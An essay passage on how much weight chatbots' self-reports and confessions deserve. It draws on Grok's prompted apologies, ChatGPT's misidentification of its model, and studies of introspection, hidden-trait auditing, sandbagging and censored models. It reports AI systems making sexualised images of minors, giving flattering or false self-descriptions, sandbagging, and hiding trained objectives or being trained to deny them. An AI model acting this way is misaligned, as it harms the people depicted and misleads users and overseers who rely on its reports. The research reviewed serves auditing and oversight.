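Some headlines presented one of Grok's answers as the reason for its suspension. The Daily Beast's headline blamed hate speech. The New Arab's *Grok suspended on X over posts accusing Israel of Gaza genocide* (2025) blamed the Gaza posts, although its opening sentence said only that the suspension came after them. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Can't Control His AI* (2025) reported at least three contradictory answers. AFP's report in Dawn, *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025), opened with Grok's conflicting answers and said that nobody had given an official explanation.

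### The apology of New Year 2026

In late December 2025, X users discovered that Grok would alter photographs of real people, and many asked it to undress women and children. One user had Grok put two young girls in "sexy underwear", and Grok posted the image. Over the following days, other users asked Grok about this image and others like it.

The dates for three of the replies below come from The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images* and The Hill's *Musk's AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* (2026), and the wording of the two quoted requests comes from Techdirt.

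| Date | Request | Grok's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December | "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened" | "I deeply regret an incident"; it was "a failure in safeguards", and xAI "is reviewing" |
| Not given | "a defiant non-apology" | "It's just pixels"; anyone who can't handle innovation should log off |
| 1 January | Whether it had made such pictures of minors | There were "isolated cases", and improvements were under way |
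| 2 January | A user raised similar concerns | "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" |

The apology and the defiant note agree that Grok made the image, which anyone could check because Grok had posted the image publicly. They disagree about whether this was serious and what xAI thought of it, and on both points Grok wrote each note with the attitude the user had requested. Other users had Grok rewrite the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a comic character from *Star Wars*. Grok would presumably have written the apology on request whether or not anyone at xAI was sorry, so as evidence of regret at the company, the apology has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

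The replies of 1 and 2 January are harder to dismiss, because nobody is known to have told Grok what to say in them. Other people could still test their claims. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written summary in a database of AI incidents, gives a figure of 23,000 images likely to depict minors between 29 December and 9 January, or more than one a minute. Most of those twelve days came after Grok had spoken of "isolated cases", so the phrase might have been less wrong at the time, but Grok had no known way of counting the images.

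As for the urgent fixes, Techdirt quotes a WIRED count from days later of at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes. X eventually imposed some limits, but this doesn't show that Grok knew of any plan. Anyone asked to guess what a company in this position would say could have guessed that it was working on a fix.

### Who was speaking for xAI

Many outlets reported the replies as an apology or an admission. Molloy (2026), in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, collected several examples, including Newsweek's "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls" and CNBC's report that Grok "blamed" lapses in safeguards. Lorenz (2026), in *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?*, found similar wording at local NBC and CBS stations and named The Guardian, Ars Technica and Yahoo News among those quoting Grok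 as apologising. IBTimes UK described the replies as both in *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'*. The Daily Beast's headline attributed an admission to X, although the quoted words came from Grok's replies to users. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, wrote that Grok was "searching for solutions".

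The articles were sometimes more accurate than their headlines. The Hill's article said that Grok had posted the apology "after a user asked for an apology", though it still presented the words as Grok's own regret. Engadget put "apology" in quotation marks. Gizmodo's *People Spent the Holidays Asking Grok to Generate Sexual Images of Children* said that a user had prompted the apology and that xAI had not issued it. According to Techdirt, Reuters later changed its headline and added more reporting.

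Mishra and Sriram (2026) report in *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'* that xAI answered an email from Reuters with "Legacy Media Lies". CTV News, which carried their story, asked xAI whether a spokesperson or the AI had written Grok's post, and got the same reply. Lorenz describes it as an automatic response to all press emails. She also quotes the technology journalist Casey Newton, who had "some sympathy" for reporters left with nothing else to quote.

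Quoting Grok didn't solve the reporters' problem. They wanted to know what had gone wrong, who at xAI knew and what the company was doing, and nothing suggests that Grok had access to any of this. The critics' larger objection is about accountability. Molloy argues that writing "Grok apologizes" leads readers to think someone at xAI has taken responsibility, which spares the company from answering questions. Lorenz compares the practice to quoting Google's search results as an official response from Google. Molloy also says that this is exactly what xAI wants. She offers no evidence of the company's intentions, but her argument doesn't need any, because the company benefits from the confusion whether or not it planned it.

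Anyone who took Grok's apology as xAI's position would have thought the company had accepted a fault that its owner, Musk, had not. Lorenz wrote on 6 January that nobody at the company had spoken out. The next day Semafor's *AI chatbot Grok under fire for sexual images* (2026) reported Musk's warning that people who generated child sexual abuse material would "suffer the same consequences" as if they had uploaded it. Musk was blaming users, while Grok's apology gave "a failure in safeguards" as the cause, which would be xAI's fault.

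A company can be responsible for what its product publishes even if that output isn't evidence of what the company knows or intends, so calling Grok's replies mere generated text doesn't let xAI disown them. Starbuck's suit depends on the same distinction, since Google could be liable for Gemini's false statements about him even if Gemini's account of Google's motives is worthless. xAI built Grok and let it post publicly under its own name, so people can reasonably hold xAI to account for the images and any false explanations of them.

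### When the company does use the bot's account

Some posts on Grok's account come from xAI. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), after Grok had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", the account posted on 8 July 2025, "We are aware of recent posts made by Grok," and said people were working to remove them. In a long apology later that week, the account blamed an update to code outside the language model and said the update had been active for 16 hours.

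Ha (2025), in *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts*, wrote that this apology appeared to be an official statement and not AI-generated, although the article's first sentence described Grok as apologising. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* attributed it to the people at xAI. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) attributed it to the chatbot, the opposite of the mistake other outlets made in January.

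The two kinds of post are hard to tell apart by style. The July posts used "we" and referred to Grok in the third person, but Grok's reply of 2 January also used "we", and its August answer in The Hill referred to "Grok itself". Technical details don't settle it either, since Gemini invented precise details about Starbuck. A better clue is whether the post answers a user's prompt, as the apology of 31 December did. Confirmation from the company would be better still, so CTV's question was a good one.

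A company's statement can also be false or self-serving, and xAI had obvious reasons in July to blame a piece of code. But such a statement commits people at the company to a claim that others can hold them to. In January 2026, X announced limits on images of people in "clothing such as bikinis". The New York Times (2026) found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the limits didn't cover Grok's own app or website.

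### ChatGPT's voice mode, September 2026

xAI gave reporters almost nothing to compare with Grok's statements. When ChatGPT's voice mode misidentified its own model, an OpenAI employee corrected it in public. In a video that a content creator called Husk posted on 13 September 2026, the voice mode gave its model as GPT-6, "pretty much" the smartest available. The employee explained that the older model it was really running on can pass questions to more powerful ones but hadn't done so in the video. Landymore, who reported the exchange two days later, calls the chatbot's claim an "admission", though it was closer to a boast.

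The mistake is understandable. Four days before the video, OpenAI's *ChatGPT kiadási megjegyzések* (2026), the Hungarian edition of its release notes, had announced that the voice mode could now use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for harder questions. GPT-6 was therefore part of the product, though it wasn't used in this conversation. It isn't known whether the model got the name from its instructions or elsewhere.

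OpenAI had itself encouraged users to trust this kind of self-report. In September 2025, its head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, wrote that the system might switch models mid-chat and that ChatGPT "will tell you which model is active when asked" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A company could make such answers reliable by supplying the chatbot with the active model's name with each message. A user who remembered Turley's assurance would have had good reason to believe the voice in the video, although he had been describing a different feature a year earlier.

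Husk had also asked ChatGPT how many times the letter "e" appears in "seventeen". ChatGPT said three, spelled the word correctly with all four, and still said three. After Husk objected several more times, it said "Alright" and nothing more. When Husk asked whether that meant it agreed, it answered, "No, it's still three." If the clip had ended at "Alright", viewers could easily have taken it for a concession.

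Husk then asked the OpenAI employee why an objection like this didn't make the voice mode pass the question to a stronger model. The employee called this a "good point".

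## Experiments on what models know about themselves

In most of the public cases, the chatbot described itself while a user was arguing with it or telling it what to write. *Strangers to Themselves* reports an experiment without that pressure. The researchers asked models how often they would do various things, then measured how often the models did them.

Researchers ran nine tests on nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Each test covered many situations, which in the sycophancy test were exam subjects. For each subject, the researchers measured how often the model gave up a correct answer when someone objected, and the model estimated that rate from a short description. The correlation between the estimates and the measured rates shows how well a model predicts where it is most likely to misbehave, though it can be high even if every estimate is too low.

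The correlation between how much of a behaviour the models estimated they would show and how much they did show averaged 0.04, so the estimates were almost useless. When the models only had to choose which of two situations would bring out more of the behaviour, the correlation rose to 0.22. The researchers suggest this is because the model doesn't have to state an incriminating number about itself when it compares, though comparisons may also just be easier.

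The estimates were also too low, by 19 percentage points on average and by 42 points on a test of misuse under pressure. Llama 3.3 70B estimated its chance of giving up a correct answer at 0% for every subject. The average of the other models' measured rates was a better guide to the subjects in which Llama gave up correct answers, and had a correlation of 0.37 with Llama's measured rates.

A denial that nobody has pressed for is therefore weak evidence too. If models with a bad habit deny it almost as often as models without it, the denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1. We learn about as little from a chatbot's denial when we simply ask whether it is biased as we do from an admission we argued it into.

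### Knowledge of chatbots in general

Even the better predictions showed little sign of knowledge specific to the model that made them. When the researchers showed each model the exact test questions, the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour rose to 0.24, but it was 0.28 when they asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do with the same questions. A model's predictions also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27). The newest and largest models did no better on direct self-reports than small ones, although the data can't rule out a modest improvement.

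On some of the nine tests, the models behaved nearly alike, so there was little specific to each one for it to report. They differed a lot on the test of demographic bias, which is the closest of the nine to what users accuse chatbots of. On that test, the models' direct self-reports had a correlation of −0.11 with their behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.26 when the models saw the questions, but their answers about AI agents in general correlated with their behaviour equally well.

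The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. The models estimated rates of harmful behaviour 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A user who keeps pressing for an admission may be trying to correct for this. Asking about AI agents in general removes much of the flattery without giving the model an accusation to agree with.

The researchers think that models learn a shared picture of AI assistants from text about them, and that nothing in training rewards a model for keeping track of its own habits. They point out that how often a model does something across thousands of conversations isn't represented in the computation behind any single reply. They gave four models further training, called fine-tuning, on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting that behaviour, but the training also changed it,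 so they were partly describing earlier versions of themselves.

### Preferences planted at random

In 2023, Perez and Long proposed a way to get better self-reports from models. Developers would train a model on many kinds of questions about itself whose answers they already knew, and avoid rewarding particular answers to disputed questions. They would then test it on kinds of questions that weren't in its training. Perez and Long also suggested checking whether the answers stay the same across contexts and variants of the model, whether they hold up against contrary evidence, and whether researchers can trace them to the internal states they describe. Other researchers have since tried versions of most of these proposals.

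Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was buying a flat. For each character they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each feature of the options, such as ceiling height. The character always chose the option with the higher score:

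score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Each *x* is how much of a feature the option has, on a common scale, and each *w* is the weight the character gives that feature. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 of these choices, without including the weights in the training text. They then told the models, in new conversations, to imagine making such a choice and to report how heavily they were weighing each feature.

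The weights that the models reported correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that best explained their actual choices. For the original models, without the fine-tuning, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats can't explain the result. The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers had not planted, the kind of transfer that Perez and Long hoped for.

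This is good evidence that a model can know something about its own tendencies that it has not read anywhere. The models in *Strangers to Themselves* probably did worse because their task was harder. Plunkett and colleagues trained their models on a simple rule, with 50 examples per character, and asked about one kind of decision, while *Strangers to Themselves* asked about rates of less clear-cut behaviour across many situations.

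Still, a correlation of 0.5 means the reports account for only about a quarter of the variation in the real weights. The models also reported what they weighed, not how they came to weigh it. A model can correctly report that it dislikes high ceilings without reporting that somebody trained it to dislike them.

### Concepts injected into the network

A model may describe itself accurately without introspecting. Claude can truthfully call itself a language model because its training taught it to, and its remark to John Menadue about Western sources may have been accurate for the same reason. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore counts a report as introspection only if it meets conditions beyond accuracy. The report must causally depend on the internal state it describes, and the model must not have inferred the answer from its own earlier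 output. The model must also have some internal representation of being in that state, a condition that Lindsey could test only indirectly.

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested Claude by changing its internal state and asking it about that state. In one test, Lindsey recorded Claude's activations, the numbers that pass through its network, as it read text in capital letters. Lindsey then subtracted the activations for a comparison text, which left a rough numerical signature of "all caps". Lindsey told Claude that a researcher might inject thoughts into it, added the signature to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

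Claude Opus 4.1 said it noticed an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. Its report came before it had written any words that could have given the concept away. With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a false alarm rate of about zero for both models.

With those rates, a "yes" is strong evidence that someone has injected a concept, but a "no" is only weak evidence against it. The model fails to report an injected concept 80% of the time, and it almost always reports nothing when there is none. The likelihood ratio of a "no" is thus about 0.8, which lowers a 50% chance of an injection only to 44%. A denial is weak evidence here because the model usually misses the concept, not because it is flattering the user. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes another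 study in which light fine-tuning raised detection to as much as 95.5%, still with no false alarms.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a chatbot why it gave an answer. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the conversation as if Claude had replied with it. In the next turn, Claude said the word was an accident. When Lindsey repeated the conversation but injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations from before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional.

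The text was the same both times, so Claude's answer must have depended partly on its earlier internal state, which a reader of the transcript could not see. But Claude's second answer was false, because Lindsey had written the word, so a report can draw on the model's internal states and still give the wrong cause.

Lindsey warns that models still fail at introspection most of the time, and that they often add details nobody can verify. For example, Claude may have been embellishing when it described the injected thought as "overly intense". The experiment confirmed only that Claude had detected something and named it correctly. Most of what people quote from chatbots' admissions is this kind of unconfirmed detail.

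### The case against introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that experiments like these don't yet establish that models can introspect. They first re-examined a type of experiment in which researchers sort sentences into two groups according to the model's internal activity as it reads them. The model sees some sentences with their group labels and has to predict the labels of new ones. Since the labels depend on the model's internal activity, predicting them correctly looks like self-knowledge.

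Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the same task, using only the words of each sentence. The classifiers did as well as the models or better. In a second version, the researchers used labels that didn't depend on the sentences' meaning, and the models' accuracy fell to roughly what they would have got by always choosing the more common label. The models had probably based their earlier answers on the sentences rather than on knowledge of themselves. Something similar may happen when a chatbot rereads a conversation and agrees that it has treated two politicians differently.

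That objection doesn't work against Lindsey, who changed the model's activations and left the text alone. Singh and colleagues object instead that the model may have noticed only that something was odd. They couldn't run the test on the same Claude models, so they used open ones and added a third kind of trial, which they call "gaslight". In these trials they injected nothing, but began the prompt by telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

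Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's result, with few false alarms on ordinary trials. But they often reported an injected thought on the gaslight trials. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an injected thought. Llama tended to report an injection, and Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened.

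This is a serious problem for anyone quoting an admission, because a user who tells a chatbot that it has a hidden agenda also puts an unusual idea into the prompt, and the model may report the effect of that idea as something it found in itself. But the gaslight prompts were much cruder than most users' accusations, and Claude might have told the two apart.

Singh and colleagues also set a stricter condition for introspection, that the model must represent its own states as states. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number gets too large would be reliable, but they wouldn't call it introspective. They are probably right about the word, but reliability matters more to someone deciding whether to believe a report. Their gaslight result, in which models reported an injection when there was none, is therefore a stronger reason to doubt such reports than their definition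 is.

### Signs of an accurate report inside the model

They conclude that behaviour alone can't settle the question and that researchers need evidence from inside the network. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) provide such evidence in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They planted random preferences in Qwen3-32B, using the same kind of characters as Plunkett and colleagues, and compared the model at different points in its training.

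Early in training, the model's choices closely followed the planted preferences, with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. A model can therefore have a strong, consistent preference and be unable to describe it. Two smaller models did worse than guessing because their reports tended to be the opposite of their choices.

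The researchers then built 32 pairs of models. Both members of a pair made good choices for the same character, but only one reported its preferences accurately. The researchers estimated which newly trained parts of each model mattered most when it chose and which mattered most when it described its choices. The overlap averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others, on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern. They also tested the models on each task with only the parts that mattered most for the other task switched on. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of their usual performance.

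So in the accurate models, the report and the behaviour seem to have had a common cause. This doesn't meet Singh and colleagues' stricter condition, which requires a separate process that monitors the first one. But it is closer to what a reader of admissions needs, which is a reason to think that the report would have been different if the behaviour had been.

The method can't yet confirm that a particular model's self-reports are accurate. The scores of the two groups overlapped, and a low score is not strong evidence that a report is wrong. The method also requires access to the network's internal numbers, so outsiders couldn't apply it to Claude or Gemini. Even Anthropic or Google would first have to show that it works for something less neatly defined than five weights.

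### Answers that move with the wording

In the experiments with planted preferences and injected concepts, researchers asked models about something they had put into the models themselves. Tests of ordinary self-reports are less encouraging, because the wording around the question can change the answer.

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four models the impossible task of submitting data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With each action, the model rated its own state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Some runs included a tool that supposedly reset the model's "internal processing state" and cleared strain, but it only returned a message that the reset was complete.

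After using a tool with a soothing description, the models lowered their distress ratings by 1.17 points on average, although the task was still impossible. A neutral status-checking tool had much less effect. The soothing description was enough to produce the drop even when the tool returned a plainer message. In two of the four models, the effect persisted despite an explicit instruction to ignore such language and rate only the progress of the task.

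Timing may explain part of the drop. The description told the models to use the tool when they noticed strain, so they may have used it when their ratings had peaked and were likely to fall anyway. This can't be the whole explanation, because ratings were also lower over entire sessions with the relief tool than with the neutral one. Szeider acknowledges that the description might have changed some real internal state, which the models then reported faithfully. Even so, the ratings did not indicate how the task was going.

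Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, looked inside models for the state that a rating is supposed to measure. They recorded 100 conversations with each of eight open models, which had 1 to 27 billion parameters. After each reply, they asked the model for a rating, such as how happy it was "right now, from 0 to 9". They also built probes, formulas that estimate from a model's activations how happy, interested, focused or impulsive its state is. A "happy" state here is one in which the activations resemble the model's activations when it is told to act happy.

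Asking the question typically moved the probe's reading by about three standard deviations, and asking about the length of the last reply moved it just as far. Where a rating matched its probe at all, the reading from before the question explained only 2% of the variation in ratings, compared with 13.6% for the reading from after it. The rating therefore mostly reflects the model's state after the question, but the researcher wanted to know its state before.

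The models' ratings depended at least partly on their activations. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed a model's activations towards one of the states, the rating for that state moved in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating followed its own probe better than any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations. Happiness did best, and its rating followed its own probe most closely in five of the eight models. In Llama 3.1 8B, though, the happiness rating was far more closely related to the probe for interest. Larger models did no better, at least up to 27 billion parameters.

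Neither experiment covered political bias or the reasons for an answer. But if politely asking a model about happiness changes the state being asked about, accusing it of bias might do the same. Any report the model then gives of its internal state could describe an effect of the accusation.

### Interviews with leading questions

When AI companies release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a long document describing how they tested the model. Some recent cards include a test resembling the public cases. For the April 2026 card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had automated interviewers question the model about 50 times on each of 17 aspects of its situation, such as its lack of long-term memory. In two further sets of interviews, the interviewer led the model towards positive answers in one set and negative answers in the other, and Anthropic compared the feelings the model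 expressed.

The card describes the model as "somewhat swayed" by the leading questions, although the model usually kept its core position and objected when the interviewer seemed too biased. Later Claude models were less easily led than earlier ones. This suggests that their self-reports depend less on who is asking, at least when the questioner only asks leading questions and doesn't argue for many turns.

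Anthropic also reworded 90 questions to sound more positive and measured the model's internal representations of emotion just before it answered. The sadness score fell by 0.007, a small change compared with the 0.043 gap between such questions and messages from distressed users. Positive wording doesn't always change a model's internal state much, at least by this measure.

An answer that Claude gives consistently can still be wrong. Nobody knows how Claude feels about its memory, if it feels anything, so the interviews can show only whether its answers change. *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a slightly later model, Claude Opus 4.7, answered questions about its welfare as if it had been trained how to answer them. An answer learned that way would pass a consistency test and stay the same under leading questions. Anthropic noticed that Claude's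 ratings of its own situation jumped with Opus 4.5, when the company made major changes to Claude's character training, but it did not establish that the changes caused the jump.

Perez and Long expected self-reports to be better evidence if they stayed consistent and if many variants of a model agreed. Both checks have weaknesses. Training may produce the consistency, and *Strangers to Themselves* found that models from different companies described themselves similarly even where they behaved differently. Agreement between models is reassuring only if their self-reports also differ when their behaviour does.

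In 83% of the interviews, Mythos Preview itself raised the concern that its self-reports were unreliable because they came from its training. The validity of its self-reports was also the newer model's most frequent concern, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September. The worry is sensible, but researchers have been writing about it for years, so Claude could repeat it without any introspection.

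The September card also reports that Mythos 5.1 asserted things it knew to be false more often than other recent Claude models when a system prompt told it to and it judged the falsehood fairly harmless. That is another reason to be wary of screenshots in which Claude describes itself.

### Training, tendencies and reasons

A model's statements about its own training are very weak evidence. None of these experiments found a model recalling how its developers had trained it or what they wanted. The closest were models that reported planted preferences, but they were describing a result of training rather than the training itself. A model presumably couldn't tell a preference that somebody planted on purpose from one it absorbed by accident from its sources. So a chatbot's claim that its developers built in a bias deserves no more weight than the documents or instructions it could have got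 the claim from.

A model's reports about its own tendencies deserve slightly more trust, but mainly under conditions that ordinary users don't create. Fine-tuning can teach a model to describe particular preferences fairly well. Without that training, a general statement such as "I treat both parties equally" or "I lean left" is very weak evidence of how the model behaves, because it mostly reflects what the model has learned about chatbots. Showing a model the exact questions improves its predictions of its own answers, but anyone who has the questions can ask them and count the answers.

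The evidence for real self-knowledge is strongest for the reasons behind a single answer, because the process that produced it took place inside the model. Claude's replies about "bread" depended on its earlier internal state. But the same experiment led Claude to claim a word it hadn't written, and even the best models missed most injected concepts. Nobody has shown that a model can pick out the real cause of a slanted political answer from several plausible ones. A chatbot's explanation of such an answer is best treated as a suggestion about what to test. For example, if it attributes the answer to a word in the prompt, the user can remove that word and see whether the answer changes.

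## Experiments that compare confessions with known facts

Psychologists have studied false confessions by accusing volunteers of things they didn't do. Kassin and Kiechel (1996), in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, gave students a fast or slow typing task and then accused them of damaging the computer by pressing a forbidden key. None of them had pressed it, and all of them denied it at first. In some sessions, a woman secretly working with the researchers then said she had seen the student press it. Overall, 69% of the students signed a confession, and the false witness raised the share from 48% to 94%. Students who typed quickly and faced the witness were also more likely to believe they had done it, and to invent details to match, than students who typed slowly with no witness.

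Because every student was innocent, the experiment gives no rate of true confessions to compare with the rate of false ones. The students may also have wondered whether they had hit the key by accident. *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm* (Russano, Meissner and colleagues, 2005) avoided both problems. Each student solved logic problems alongside a woman who was working with the researchers. She asked some students, but not others, for help with a problem they were supposed to solve alone, and most of those she asked broke the rules by helping. An experimenter who didn't know who was guilty then accused every student of sharing answers and asked for a signed confession, up to four times if the student refused. He offered some students sympathy and excuses, some a deal, some both and some neither.

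| Tactics | Guilty students who confessed | Innocent students who confessed | Likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt after a confession, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46% | 6% | 7.7 | 88% |
| A deal | 72% | 14% | 5.1 | 84% |
| Sympathy and excuses | 81% | 18% | 4.5 | 82% |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.0 | 67% |

The tactics got more confessions from guilty students, but they increased false confessions by a larger factor. Each group had only about 37 students, so the 6% is about two people and the first ratio is a rough estimate. The pattern still makes sense, because once most of the guilty have confessed, extra pressure mainly adds false confessions. Offering a deal on top of sympathy raised the rate of true confessions by 6 percentage points and the rate of false ones by 25.

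Outside the laboratory, investigators don't know who is guilty, so they look for details that only the culprit would know. Such a detail supports a confession if it proves true and the suspect couldn't have learned it from the news or the interrogator. Outside facts can also show which of two confessions to believe. Russano and colleagues recount how five teenage boys confessed in 1989 to the rape and assault of a jogger in New York's Central Park. No physical evidence conclusively linked them to the crime, but they served up to 12 years in prison. Matias Reyes, a convicted murderer and rapist, later confessed to committing the crime alone, and DNA from the scene confirmed his guilt.

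### Where the comparison with people fails

A model questioned about its training usually doesn't know what happened, so it is more like the typists, who couldn't be sure what their fingers had done, than the students who knew they had shared answers. A student may also sign to avoid an angry professor, but a model has no professor to fear, so sympathy or a deal could affect it quite differently. The rule about details is harder to apply to models because they easily invent exact details, as Google's did about Robby Starbuck.

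In one way, though, models are easier to study than human suspects, because they can be copied. Researchers can train a trait into one copy of a model, leave another copy alone, and ask both the same questions hundreds of times, with no memory carried over from earlier interviews.

### Models with a trait that researchers put there

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden traits. One version flatters every user, for example, while another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained half of the models on example conversations in which an assistant showed the trait. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents in which evaluators found the trait in a fictional model called PRISM-4, and then told these models that they were PRISM-4. To confirm that the training had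 worked, they put each model through 50 scenarios that invited the trait and compared its behaviour with the original Llama's.

When asked, all of the models trained on documents confessed frequently, but most of those trained on examples did not confess reliably, even though they had learned the behaviour. Because many of the models readily confessed, the researchers then trained all of them further to deny their traits.

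This is a reason for caution about real chatbots. A chatbot that picks up a political lean from the slant of millions of ordinary sentences may be unable to describe it, because it learned the lean from examples. But if its training data also includes articles accusing similar chatbots of that lean, it can repeat their description. A confession may therefore depend more on descriptions of such chatbots in the training data than on how the model behaves.

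### How often models confess to traits they lack

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) mainly tested lie detectors, but they also asked ordinary models about traits nobody had trained into them. They used 40 questions for each of four AuditBench traits: inventing citations, withholding help that might harm animals, praising Anthropic's researchers uncritically and promoting itself. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely confessed to each trait on 17.5% to 20% of the questions. Two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters did so on 0% to 2.5%. If Llama and Qwen models that do have a trait confess to it about equally often, a confession from one of the Qwen models is stronger evidence than the same confession from Llama.

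"Falsely" here means that nobody trained the model to have the trait. Ordinary language models sometimes invent citations, so Llama's admission may have been partly true. But the researchers wanted to know whether the model invented them deliberately, and an ordinary tendency to make mistakes wouldn't justify answering yes.

These percentages give only the denominator of a likelihood ratio. Finding the numerator would require putting the same questions to copies of Llama that do have the traits. Cooney and colleagues made this kind of comparison for a different trait, using a copy of Llama that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the preference models that score replies during training, and to hide this. They put yes-or-no questions to both this copy and the ordinary Llama. For 11 of the questions, "yes" was the correct answer only for the trained copy. The trained copy said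 yes to three of these and the ordinary Llama to four, a ratio of 0.75.

Eleven questions are too few to show that a yes was evidence *against* the charge, and the trained copy had learned to hide its objective. But the answers were also inconsistent. Ordinary Llama said yes to having a "hidden objective" and no to having a "secret objective". The trained copy denied having a secret objective, then said yes when asked whether it had a secret objective to take over the world.

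Cooney and colleagues asked similar questions about sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. Five models that had learned to sandbag all admitted it when asked in general terms. Both ordinary Llama models in the comparison also said they did it, while ordinary models from Google and OpenAI denied it. An admission would therefore be good evidence of sandbagging from a model that resembled the Google and OpenAI ones, but almost no evidence from a Llama model.

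The sandbagging models did worse on details. All five said yes when asked whether they underperformed only on a particular set of school maths problems, and all five said yes when asked whether they did so only on hacking exercises where they had tools. Each statement was true of one model, and no model could fit both. The general confession was true, but the specific answers had a likelihood ratio of 1, because the models agreed to each detail whether or not it was right. Someone who had asked only about the maths problems could have been confident in an answer that was wrong about four of the five models.

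### Matching rates of true and false confession

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, measured both rates for all 14 AuditBench traits. They trained copies of Llama 70B that each acquired one trait, and a control copy that went through the same process without acquiring any. They asked each copy 50 questions, such as "What makes you different from other AI assistants?", and collected four answers to each. Another model judged whether the answers revealed the trait.

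With the system prompt that drew the most confessions, the control copy falsely confessed to 12 of the traits in at most 1.5% of its answers. The copies with a trait confessed in about 65% of theirs on average, which works out at about 59% for those 12 traits. The likelihood ratio for them is therefore about 40 on average, high enough to take an even chance to about 98%. (All of these rates are the highest that each copy reached at any point in its training.)

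The other two traits were secretly wanting the user to become attached and promoting itself. Copies with these traits confessed in 100% and 97% of their answers, but the control copy confessed to each in 16.5% of its answers, so the copies with the traits confessed only about six times as often. When pressed to name a goal, the control often made one up about keeping users engaged or promoting its fictional developer. Ordinary Llama did the same before any extra training, though less often.

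People commonly accuse chatbots of these things. When a model has no real answer, it seems to confess to a familiar charge, and is right only if that charge happens to be true. "My sources lean Western" and "my makers want to protect themselves" are familiar charges too, so the rate of false confessions to them may be higher than the 1.5% figure. But the control copy almost never confessed to favouring Russia, and nobody has measured the rate for the political biases that people usually allege.

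The wording of the questions probably also kept false confessions low. Prasanna and colleagues asked open questions, so the control had to come up with a trait itself. Cooney and colleagues named the trait in their questions, and ordinary Llama confessed to three of the same traits 20% of the time. The two groups used different instructions and different versions of the model, so wording may not explain the whole difference. But the second rate is at least thirteen times the first, and users who accuse a chatbot of bias nearly always name the bias.

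### Facts that censored models withhold

Planted traits are artificial, and a chatbot with a real habit of concealment may behave differently. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to avoid politically sensitive subjects. They asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The models often gave false answers but sometimes gave correct ones, so they evidently had the information.

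The researchers established the facts by asking an uncensored OpenAI model each question 20 times. They kept the more than 1,500 facts that appeared in at least three of its answers and that another company's model confirmed. They could then count how many of these facts a censored answer mentioned and how many it contradicted.

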